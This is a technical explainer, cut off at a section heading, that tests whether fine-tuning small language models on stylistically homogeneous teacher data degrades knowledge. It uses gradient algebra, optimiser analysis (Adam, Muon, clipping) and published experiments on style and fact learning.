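# Why fine-tuning on stylistically homogeneous data degrades knowledge in small models

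## The problem and the claims to be tested

A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, from a very large body of general text. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For small models, which in this report have up to about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a larger model often writes those examples, and they tend to share its style. After fine-tuning, the small model is sometimes worse at answering factual questions than it was before.

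In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers. The example answer in the paper has an overview paragraph, then a list, then a summary. Their models copied this structure, along with ChatGPT's typical length and authoritative tone. The 7B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge about Wikipedia entities, fell from 17 to 10.

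One explanation is that nearly every example taught the same layout and tone, so these took up most of what the training could change, at the expense of both the facts in the answers and the facts the model already had. This explanation combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Separating them requires a few basic concepts.

### How fine-tuning works

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training penalises it for giving the actual next token a low probability, and the usual penalty is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. A token that the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69, a token at one in a hundred costs 4.6, and a certainty costs nothing. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer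 $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the sum over the answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$.

The gradient is the list of slopes of this loss, one for each weight in the model. It gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, steps roughly the other way, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, often a few dozen.

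*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient of the loss at the model's output. For each candidate token, the gradient is the predicted probability, minus one if that token is the correct one. A correct token predicted at probability 0.99 therefore has a gradient of −0.01, and one predicted at 0.01 has a gradient of −0.99. The formula doesn't distinguish facts from style, so it treats the name of a capital city the same way as the word "Overall" at the start of a closing paragraph.

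Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to chosen example texts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training models after pretraining, describes it as imitation, in which the model's output takes on the examples' format, phrasing and the general shape of a good answer after a few thousand examples. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that the examples in current training pipelines are increasingly synthetic data, which is text written by a language model. The model that writes them is the teacher and the model that trains on them is the student.

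Teacher models have recognisable writing styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and about 50% of the time from the first token alone. When they asked a set of smaller models for plain text without lists or bold type, the classifier's accuracy on those models fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, so a teacher's style goes well beyond its formatting. A developer who takes all the training data from one teacher therefore gets a good deal of stylistic uniformity, even without intending to.

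Developers can fine-tune a model in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, writes the corrected weight matrix as $W + \gamma BA$, where $W$ is the original matrix, $\gamma$ is a constant, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds almost 17 million numbers, while at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 65,000. The rank limits how much the correction can store. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded its capacity. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA also seems to concentrate its changes in particular places, such as the openings of sentences,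 which matters here because openings carry a lot of style.

### How researchers measure what a model knows

The most direct test is closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer a factual question without reference material. But this also tests the form of the answer. Gudibande and colleagues scored Natural Questions by exact match with a reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can lose points on such a test even if its knowledge is unchanged. This tendency to produce the fine-tuning format when the prompt calls for another is called format specialization. Gudibande and colleagues themselves suspected a tension between their conversational training data and the benchmarks.

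Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, mostly avoid that problem because the model only has to pick a letter. But they can miss damage. In the experiments reported in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, student models trained on another model's chat answers mostly kept their MMLU scores, while some did much worse on mathematics problems that need long reasoning.

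The third measure is the loss on general text. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on biomedical abstracts. They called the fall in loss on such abstracts "learning" and the rise in loss on ordinary web text "forgetting". This measure is sensitive and needs no questions or answer keys. But a model that has come to expect academic prose will also show a higher loss on web text, even if it has lost no facts. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses an even broader definition, which counts any change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This report uses "forgetting" to mean a fall in performance on something the model could do before, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

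Whatever the measure, the result depends heavily on training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes. The gentler of two runs ended 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. Training settings also affect comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reported that LoRA does less damage, but Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, attribute that result to comparing the methods at a single learning rate each. When they tried a range of rates, they could match every LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. So a drop after training on uniform text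 is not enough to show that the text caused it, because a lower learning rate might have avoided it.

### Style and content

A text's content is its facts, topic and reasoning steps. Its style is its tone, sentence patterns, connectives, layout and length, to the extent that these can vary without changing the content. A dataset is stylistically homogeneous when nearly all its examples share one style, regardless of topic.

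Style and content are separable in practice if someone can change one and leave the other alone. Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT rewrite abstracts by altering only the style, only the topic or only the facts, and human judges found that about 95% of the rewrites followed the instruction. One original abstract defines myeloid sarcoma, a rare tumour, as an "extramedullary" mass of immature myeloid cells. The casual rewrite describes the cells as "hanging out somewhere other than where they're supposed to be". This keeps most of the meaning but loses the fact that the mass is outside the bone marrow, which is what "extramedullary" means. As Zhang and Wu say, terminology is part of both content and style, so a model that learns to write "extramedullary" learns a habit of medical prose and an anatomical fact together.

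Another approach classifies individual tokens. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) separates style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", from capability tokens, such as numbers and code. This makes it easy for a training program to treat the two kinds differently. However, the approach handles layout and length badly, because no single token determines them, and it doesn't help with the word "extramedullary".

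Style and content are also correlated in real datasets. Sun and colleagues could still identify the source model more than 90% of the time after another model had paraphrased or translated the texts, which suggests that part of a teacher's signature lies in the content of its texts. *Style or Content?* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise styles from data in which the styles shared their content to varying degrees. With full overlap, the classifier's score for matching texts by content dropped below 0.2 by the twentieth pass through the data. With no overlap, it stayed above 0.8 because content remained a good clue to style. Replacing one teacher with five therefore changes the content of the training data as well as its style, and either change could explain an improvement.

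### Two kinds of harm

"Degrades knowledge" can mean that the student fails to learn the new facts in its training data, or that it loses facts it had before. Both happened in the imitation case. The fall from 17 to 10 is a loss of earlier knowledge, at least as far as the test can measure it. The student also failed to learn, because ChatGPT scored 31 and training on tens of thousands of its answers brought the student no closer to that score.

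A model can fail to learn new facts without forgetting old ones, as happens when the learning rate is zero. Different factors also affect the two problems. In experiments with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, *From Style to Facts* found that new facts generalised much better from question-and-answer data than from article-style text, so the form of the data affects learning. That finding does not show what happens to old facts.

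Fine-tuning can make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew, for reasons that have little to do with style. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on separate sets of 1,920 short factual questions. The sets used the same prompt templates but differed in how well the model already knew the answers. They then tested the model on other facts that it had known well before fine-tuning. It got 93.2% of these right after training on well-known facts, but only 83.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly. Retention differed by almost ten points even though the training examples had the same form. A fair test of the style explanation therefore has to hold the content fixed, which a lot of the available evidence does not do.

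A net score can hide how much a model forgets, because newly learned answers offset forgotten ones. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and counted 168 MMLU answers learned and 188 forgotten. A single accuracy figure would have shown only a small decline, equal to 20 answers.

### Five claims and two rivals

With these distinctions in place, the explanation comes apart into five claims.

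1. A shared style dominates the gradient early in fine-tuning. If every answer in a batch opens the same way, the pushes towards that opening add up, while the pushes from unrelated facts partly cancel. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, hold a strong version, in which frequent, easy tokens "monopolize the gradient budget" throughout. The word "early" makes the claim weaker and more plausible. As *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) points out, tokens that a model already predicts with confidence produce very small gradients, so a style should lose its grip on the gradient once the student has learned it.
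2. This moves the student's style prior, the probability it gives to a style before it has seen any text that reveals which style is coming.
3. The move does harm, either to the learning of new content or to old knowledge. Most of the dispute is here. A student could learn a style quickly and thoroughly and be none the worse for it, and *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* takes exactly that view of the ordinary case, in which the student is a base model fresh from pretraining. So, in effect, does the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches which formats to use and leaves knowledge where it was.
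4. Small models suffer more than large ones.
5. Training data in varied styles prevents the harm. This could hold even if the first claim is false, for instance because data from many sources also has richer content.

In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the uniform format of synthetic question-answer pairs leads to "pattern overfitting" and shifts the model's output distribution. Their argument is close to the first three claims, but the harm they report is to instruction-following rather than knowledge.

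Two rival accounts explain the fall in scores differently. The first is that scores fall because the style is unfamiliar to the student, not because it is uniform. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* argues this for reasoning, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) similarly links the forgetting at each step to the mismatch between model and data. The second is that the knowledge is still in the weights but the student no longer retrieves it. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) proposes this for Qwen-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. After training on synthetic solutions, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 46.2% to 39.7%, and its answers drew less on background knowledge than before.

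## The gradient argument, step by step

The first of the five claims, that a shared style dominates the gradient early in fine-tuning, rests on a short piece of algebra. The algebra is sound, but people often conclude from it that the model learns less content, which requires further argument.

### The term that every document shares

Suppose every document $x$ in a dataset has some property $c$, such as a style, and a reader can always tell from the document that it has it. The probability of the document is then the probability of the property times the probability of the document given the property, or $p(x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$. Taking logarithms and averaging over $N$ documents gives

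$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid c) + \log p(c)$$

The left side is the average loss with its sign reversed. On the right, the first term depends on what each document contains, while $\log p(c)$ is the same for all of them. Zhang, Li and Wu set out this identity in *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) and inferred that raising $p(c)$ will probably reduce the loss faster than improving the predictions for particular documents, because a higher $p(c)$ lowers the loss on every document. Their experiments used a topic, medicine, as the property, but the algebra is the same for a style.

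Suppose a model's prior for the teacher's style starts at 1%. Raising it to nearly 100% reduces the loss by about $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, per document (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Over 10,000 documents, this single change reduces the total loss by about 46,000 nats. Raising the probability of a fact from 1% to nearly 100% also reduces the loss by about 4.6 nats, but if the fact occurs in only one document, that is the total reduction.

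The probabilities of all styles add up to one, so raising the probability of the trained style lowers that of the others. If the trained style rises from 1% to 99.9%, the other styles together fall from 99% to 0.1%. Assuming those styles keep their relative proportions, the total loss on a document in one of them rises by about 6.9 nats.

With these numbers, learning the style can reduce the loss by at most 4.6 nats per document, or less than 0.01 nats per token in a 500-token document. If each document also contains ten facts to which the model would have assigned a probability of 1%, learning them can reduce the loss by 46 nats, ten times as much. The style is the largest single gain, but it need not account for most of the total.

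Most of the style term also comes from the start of a document, because a few sentences usually reveal the style whatever the prior was. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern with their medical textbooks. Fine-tuning changed the loss mostly on the first few tokens, lowering it on the textbooks and raising it on general web text.

### Adding up the gradients

A geometric version of this argument goes back to *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020). The average gradient is strongest in the directions where the gradients of different examples agree, so training favours changes that help many examples at once. Chatterjee offered this as a reason why neural networks generalise well. The argument about style uses the same mechanism to explain why fine-tuning on stylistically homogeneous data degrades knowledge.

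Write the gradient of example $i$ as $g_i = s + u_i$, where $s$ is the part that all examples share and $u_i$ is the example's own part. Let $s$ have length 1 and each $u_i$ length 3, so that content outweighs style three to one in every single example. If the $u_i$ are uncorrelated, their average over a batch of $B$ examples has a typical length of $3/\sqrt{B}$, while the average of the shared part is still $s$. For a batch of 64:

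$$\text{style part} = 1, \qquad \text{content part} \approx \frac{3}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{3}{8}$$

Style makes up 10% of the squared length of each example's gradient, but about 88% of the squared length of the batch's gradient. Its share reaches half at a batch size of 9 and keeps growing as batches get larger.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) defines a measure of this agreement called coherence. Coherence is 1 when all the examples have the same gradient, and 1/64 for a batch of 64 gradients at right angles to one another. It is about 0.11 in the example above, so a style can dominate the average even when the individual gradients have little in common.

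Real content overlaps more than the $u_i$ do. Documents about medicine share vocabulary and background facts as well as a style, and the gradients for the vocabulary and facts add up just as the style gradients do. A large shared gradient therefore doesn't necessarily come from style.

### Dominance is not displacement

None of this shows that the model learns less content. In the example, the content part is 3/8 whether the style part is 1, 0 or 100. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by the learning rate times the sum of the two parts, so deleting the style part would not change how far the content part moves them, at least for that step. Shen and colleagues write that fitting easy tokens exhausts the "optimization budget", but plain gradient descent has no fixed budget, and a bigger style gradient makes the whole step bigger.

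Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They put a sentence naming the source before each medical document but did not train on that sentence, which removed most of the pull towards the topic. If that pull had been keeping the model from learning the facts, the model should have learned more of them without it. Instead, it scored about the same on questions about the material and forgot less. This evidence concerns topic, not style, but it suggests that a property shared across the training documents can increase forgetting without interfering with the learning of new facts.

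Style can displace content only if something makes the two compete. Several mechanisms could do this, and not all of them would cause the same kind of harm.

Many training programs use **gradient clipping**, which limits the length of the whole gradient, often to 1.0, by scaling down every component by the same factor when the gradient exceeds the limit. A large style part therefore shrinks the content part too. In the example, the total length is about 1.07, so clipping reduces the content part only from 0.375 to 0.35. If the style part were 10, clipping would reduce the content part to 0.037. Zhang and colleagues measured gradient lengths between 1 and 2 before fine-tuning began. At those lengths, clipping at 1.0 shrinks the content part by at most about half.

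An extreme case shows that the mechanism is real. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Telugu text. On about 20% of the steps, one enormous gradient caused an overflow when the gradient's length was calculated, and clipping then set the whole batch's gradients to zero. The cause was a defect in how the model represented rare tokens, and ordinary stylistic data produces no gradients near that size. Clipping also shortens the steps that might damage old knowledge, so it could explain slow learning but is unlikely to explain forgetting.

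**Adam** is a more likely culprit, because most fine-tuning uses this optimiser or a close variant. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of the running average of its square, a ratio that *Adam* (2014) loosely calls the signal-to-noise ratio. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) rewrites the resulting step size, relative to the learning rate, as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{NSR}^2}}$$

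where NSR is the noise in the weight's gradient divided by the size of its average. A weight whose gradient always points the same way takes a full step, however small the gradient is. A weight with ten times as much noise as signal takes about a tenth of a step. This removes any advantage that style has from sheer size, but it rewards consistency, and a uniform style is very consistent.

Style and content compete most directly where they affect the same weight. Suppose the batch gradient on one weight consists of a constant 1 from style and a fluctuation of typical size 3/8 from content. If we ignore the averaging in Adam's numerator, then without the style term Adam would divide the fluctuation by 3/8, giving it a typical size of 1. With the style term, Adam divides it by about 1.07, giving 0.35, so the content moves the weight about a third as far even though its gradient hasn't changed.

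The effect can also continue after the style gradient disappears. With β2 at its common setting of 0.999, Adam's average of squared gradients reaches back about a thousand steps, which is longer than many fine-tuning runs. If the style gradient in this example vanished after 50 steps, the content gradient at step 400 would still move the weight only about three quarters as far as it would have if there had been no style gradient.

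If Adam is responsible, a different optimiser should reduce the problem with the data unchanged. There is some theory in favour of this. Muon, a newer optimiser, gives equal weight to all the independent directions in a gradient matrix. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, analysed a one-layer classifier whose classes come in groups of $n$. Each class has a feature of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and one of strength $b$ that is its own. They compared how strongly the trained classifier separates groups with how strongly it separates classes within a group. That ratio is

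$$\frac{\sqrt{a^2 n + b^2}}{b} \ \text{ under Muon}, \qquad 1 + \frac{an}{b} \ \text{ under Adam}$$

With $a = b$ and 100 classes per group, it is about 10 under Muon and 101 under Adam. Plain gradient descent is also more biased towards the shared feature than Muon is, except when the loss is already extremely small.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found a related difference in practice. On a task where a few facts were common and many were rare, Muon and Adam both learned the common facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better. When they switched optimisers for one part of a language model at a time, most of the benefit came from using Muon on the weights that earlier research had linked to storing facts. Neither paper varied style, so this is still a prediction for fine-tuning.

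Large learning rates can also make groups of examples compete. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to tell cars from trucks at the edge of stability, where steps are about as large as they can be without making training unstable. They compared each run with a copy in which they halved the learning rate. The larger steps sped up learning on a set of unusual images that all differed from the rest in the same way, and slowed it on typical and borderline images. When the unusual images differed in random directions instead, the advantage largely disappeared. Of the results here, this is the closest to true displacement by a shared gradient, but it comes from image classifiers with two classes, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

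**Shared parameters** matter most for old knowledge. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived how one training step on an example $x_u$ with answer $y_u$ changes the model's predictions for some other input $x_o$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's predicted distribution, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G$ is the residual, the prediction minus the correct answer. $K$ measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two inputs depend on its weights, and $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log probability. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike and $K$ is therefore large.

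Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same spillover could make a language model answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Training on a uniform style pushes the model in nearly the same direction at every step, so even a small effect on unrelated prompts can accumulate. The formula allows this to damage the recall of old facts, but whether it does depends on how strongly $K$ links that recall to the style, which only experiments can show.

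Conflict between gradients is different from a shared pull. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes "zero-sum learning" in pretraining, in which the gradients of different examples become opposed and progress on one cancels progress on another. A uniform style is the one thing all the examples share, so it isn't an obvious source of such conflict.

Limited capacity looks like an even weaker explanation. Zhang and Wu found that facts take a lot of capacity to learn. But if style is as easy to learn as the argument assumes, it shouldn't use much capacity, except perhaps in a LoRA of very low rank.

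### Why the pull should fade

The residual in Ren and Sutherland's formula shrinks as the model comes to expect the style, which also limits how long the style can dominate. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) confirmed this in a real model during reinforcement learning, where the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability.

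How quickly this happens is easy to work out if we treat the style as a single yes-or-no choice that one score controls. With small steps, moving the probability of the style from $p_0$ to $p_1$ takes a training time of

$$t = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Going from 1% to 50% takes 5.6 units of time and gains 3.9 of the available 4.6 nats. Reaching 90% takes 15.8 units in total, and reaching 99% takes 108. Most of the gain comes early, and the style produces very little gradient for the long stretch that follows.

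*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) likewise objects that the general idea of coherent gradients holds only at the very beginning of training, when the model still gets most examples wrong. Once it gets the ordinary ones right, a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, argue that a shared output format dominates the gradient. Their measurements show this at the start of fine-tuning but much less by step 400.

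This is a problem for the strong version of the claim. Shen and colleagues write it as an inequality, with the expected gradient much larger for easy tokens than for hard ones. They add that training drives the loss on easy tokens to nearly zero, but at that point the gradient on those tokens is nearly zero too. Easy tokens could still dominate by outnumbering hard ones, but it would take about 99 style tokens predicted at 99%, with gradients all in the same direction, to match one factual token predicted at 1%. That might happen with some very formulaic datasets, but it doesn't hold for fine-tuning in general.

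Early stopping can produce the same symptoms even if style and facts don't compete. If a developer ends the run when the loss levels off after its initial fall, the model has learned the style but few of the facts, because it learns facts more slowly. With more training, it would learn them too. Adam's long memory, in contrast, would make the model learn facts more slowly than in an otherwise identical run on text in a familiar style. Measuring both runs at several points would help to distinguish these explanations.

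### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

People often support the style explanation with an older idea, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies this idea to language models and lists stylistic cues, memorised phrases and topic among the features that can predict a text. According to the paper, a low loss means that the model has used whichever feature was easiest.

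Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the tendency into a calculation. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training data, with a total cost of

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose one model takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 2 bits per example, and a richer one takes 10,100 bits and wastes 1. The simple model is cheaper below 10,000 examples and the richer one above. In tests on images of digits with misleading colours, networks changed the feature they relied on in the way this theory predicts.

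That supports "style first" much better than "style instead of content". Under the theory, the simple feature is the better choice only until there is enough data to justify the complicated one. The implication for facts is gloomier, because a fact that appears in a single document saves bits only once. Adding more documents about other things never makes that fact worth storing, but repeating it would.

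It is also unclear whether simplicity is what matters. *Position* (2026), which reviews research on training dynamics, points out that the bias may be towards frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just happen to be common. A uniform style is both simple and extremely common, so its effects can't show which property is responsible. The distinction would matter for remedies, because mixing in other styles makes each style rarer but no more complicated.

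*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one demonstration, the researchers brightened all the dog pictures and darkened all the cat pictures in a training set, then tested the network on unaltered pictures. Brightness alone was enough to classify every training picture, so training put little pressure on the network to learn what the animals look like.

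*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. It proves that this happens in a simplified two-class network with cross-entropy loss, when the features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. The cause is the same shrinking residual as before. Once the strong feature produces the right answer, the example's gradient nearly disappears, leaving almost no signal for learning the weaker feature.

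Shen and colleagues cite this work in support of their claim, but it applies poorly to style and facts. Starvation requires a strong feature that solves the same prediction as the weak one. Brightness can replace the shape of a dog because both predict the label "dog". A teacher's style can help predict that a closing paragraph begins with "Overall", but not that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Until the model learns this fact, the token "Canberra" keeps its full residual, however well the model has learned the style.

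Gradient starvation is a real danger, however, when a feature of the form predicts the content. If the correct option in a multiple-choice dataset is usually the longest, for example, a model can learn to pick by length and get most of the answers right without knowing the subject. This is a flaw in the design of the questions, and a dataset can be completely uniform in style without having it.

### What a mixture of styles changes

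If uniformity causes the pull, variety should remove it. The identity shows when this works. Suppose a fraction $q_k$ of the documents is in style $k$, and the model's prior for that style is $p_k$. The shared term $\log p(c)$ then becomes an average over the styles, $\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. It is highest when the model's priors match the proportions in the data, so the most that the model can gain by adjusting its priors is

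$$\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, applied here to the data and the model's predictions. The number of styles in the data affects it only by changing how far apart those two distributions are.

| Styles in the training data | Model's prior for each | Gain available per document |
|---|---|---|
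| One | 1% | 4.6 nats |
| Ten, in equal shares | 1% | 2.3 nats |
| Ten, in equal shares | 10% | 0 |
| One | 90% | 0.1 nats |

The average gradient push on the score of style $k$ is proportional to $q_k - p_k$. When the mixture matches the model's predictions, individual documents still push the score, but their pushes cancel over a large enough batch, just as the pushes from unrelated facts do.

So in this example, replacing one unfamiliar teacher with ten equally unfamiliar ones removes only half of the pull. Training on a single style that the model already uses 90% of the time removes almost all of it, even though the data are as uniform as the original teacher's.

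## Experiments that separate the learning of style from the learning of facts

The algebra predicts that a model fine-tuned on uniform text will quickly shift towards its style, mostly at the start of a document. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 looked for such shifts in real language models and remain the most direct tests of the first two claims. Zhang and Wu compared the probabilities that a model gives to the same text in different styles. Wang and colleagues followed a model as it learned to answer everything with "True" or "False". Zhang and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning what all its training documents had in common. None of their models is newer than LLaMA 2, from 2023. Later experiments also found that style and format shift fast, but their results complicate the explanation of how the shift affects knowledge.

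### The same text in different styles

Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. To see what changed, they tested the models on ChatGPT's rewrites of 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web text. Besides casual versions, the test texts included abstracts in the style of rap, abstracts on unrelated topics such as finance, and abstracts made false by randomly swapping biomedical terms.

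An abstract and its casual version should differ only in style, so the model's preference between them is an estimate of its preference between the two styles. Averaging over $N$ such pairs gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{style A}\mid\text{topic})}{p(\text{style B}\mid\text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_i^A) - \log p(x_i^B)\right]$$

which is the difference between the model's average losses on the two sets of texts. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA 2 13B had a loss of about 1.73 nats per token on the original abstracts and 1.82 on the casual versions, so it already preferred the academic style by 0.09 nats per token. If that gap widens during fine-tuning, the style prior has moved. The same subtraction works for topics and for facts.

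The gap widened roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training abstracts. The preference for academic text over rap grew more than the preference for academic over casual text. The topic prior also moved strongly towards biomedicine. The preference for true statements over altered ones changed much more slowly.

Zhang and Wu also estimated how much each factor contributed to the total change in loss by varying one factor at a time. Topic and style together accounted for most of the fall in loss on PubMed and most of the rise on C4. Facts accounted for a small part of both, although that part grew steadily with training.

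PubMed is as uniform in topic as it is in style, so not all of this can be attributed to style. But the shifts in topic and style do seem to be separate. The preference for biomedical topics grew by similar amounts across styles, and the preference for academic style grew by similar amounts across topics, except with very small training sets. This is good evidence for the second claim, that fine-tuning moves the style prior.

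The factual comparison is cruder than the stylistic one. In one example, an abstract about kidney transplant patients was changed to describe people with "brain-pancreas" grafts, while all the percentages stayed the same. A model can assign that version a low probability because it is absurd, even if it has learned nothing about the study. Still, the measure followed a curve similar to that of the model's accuracy on the clinical parts of MMLU, so it seems to track medical knowledge.

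The timing also matches the prediction. The shifts in topic and style were strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, where the models learned them from only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, or about 16 to 160 steps at a batch size of 64. Beyond the hundredth token, the shifts were much weaker but continued to grow with more data. A prior that settles early doesn't explain this slower growth. That growth may come from learning the details of academic prose, which would keep helping after the earlier tokens have made the type of text clear. Factual learning was fairly even across token positions.

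Learning style and topic also required very little capacity. Training a few hundredths of a percent of the parameters with LoRA shifted both priors about as far as full fine-tuning did. Training so few parameters considerably limited factual learning once the training set was large.

Models may learn facts more slowly than style mainly because there is more to learn. *From Style to Facts* describes two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After fine-tuning on replies in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, the models wrote in a tone that a judge model matched to the right one 96.3% of the time. After fine-tuning on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, they answered only 11% of questions about those events. But by the paper's estimate, a tone amounts to about 5 bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts. Also, only the tone test used the same kind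 of prompt as the training data.

The researchers then varied such factors separately in about 4,000 experiments. Facts about a character that the model should play were about as hard to learn as facts about the outside world. The researchers also trained on the Wikipedia articles until the loss stopped falling. The models had fitted the articles by then but still couldn't answer the questions, which is hard to explain by saying that learning the style left too little training for the facts.

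Zhang and Wu also tested what LLaMA 2 7B could still do after training on a million abstracts at different learning rates, because their likelihood measurements don't show this directly. They used three standard tests, including HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. The scores below are percentages, with five worked examples in the prompt.

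| Learning rate | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.1 | 53.2 | 46.6 |
| 0.000003 | 77.8 | 52.5 | 46.5 |
| 0.00001 | 76.9 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.00002 | 75.2 | 46.1 | 42.1 |

At the lowest of these rates, which Zhang and Wu used for their main experiments on LLaMA, the topic and style priors shifted substantially, but the MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. Loss on general text can therefore rise without a comparable loss of facts. Zhang and Wu call the shift in priors the main cause of forgetting, but that conclusion follows from defining forgetting in terms of loss.

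The higher learning rates caused damage and also produced larger shifts in topic and style. This is only weak evidence that the shifts caused the damage, because a higher learning rate makes every change to the weights larger. The higher rates did not improve factual learning.

The model still learned some medicine from the uniform abstracts. At the lowest rate, its average score on six clinical subjects in MMLU rose from 47.1 to 48.7. That is a small gain for a million abstracts. It might have been larger if the same facts had been written in varied styles, but Zhang and Wu didn't test this.

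Zhang and Wu came closest to testing the uniformity explanation when they repeated the experiment on court opinions and on reviews of car products. The style prior moved less on the reviews, as that explanation predicts, and they attribute this to the reviews' more varied style. However, the reviews are also mostly casual and so probably closer to ordinary web text, so familiarity could explain the result equally well.

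They also tried mixing Wikipedia text into the training data. This reduced the shifts only modestly, though it didn't slow factual learning, and they concluded that a large reduction might require far more general text than biomedical text. They suggested, but didn't test, two remedies that would need less compute. One is to ignore the loss on the first few tokens of each document. The other is to train a very small LoRA, which should learn mostly topic and style, and subtract its weights from those of a fully fine-tuned model.

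### Format specialization

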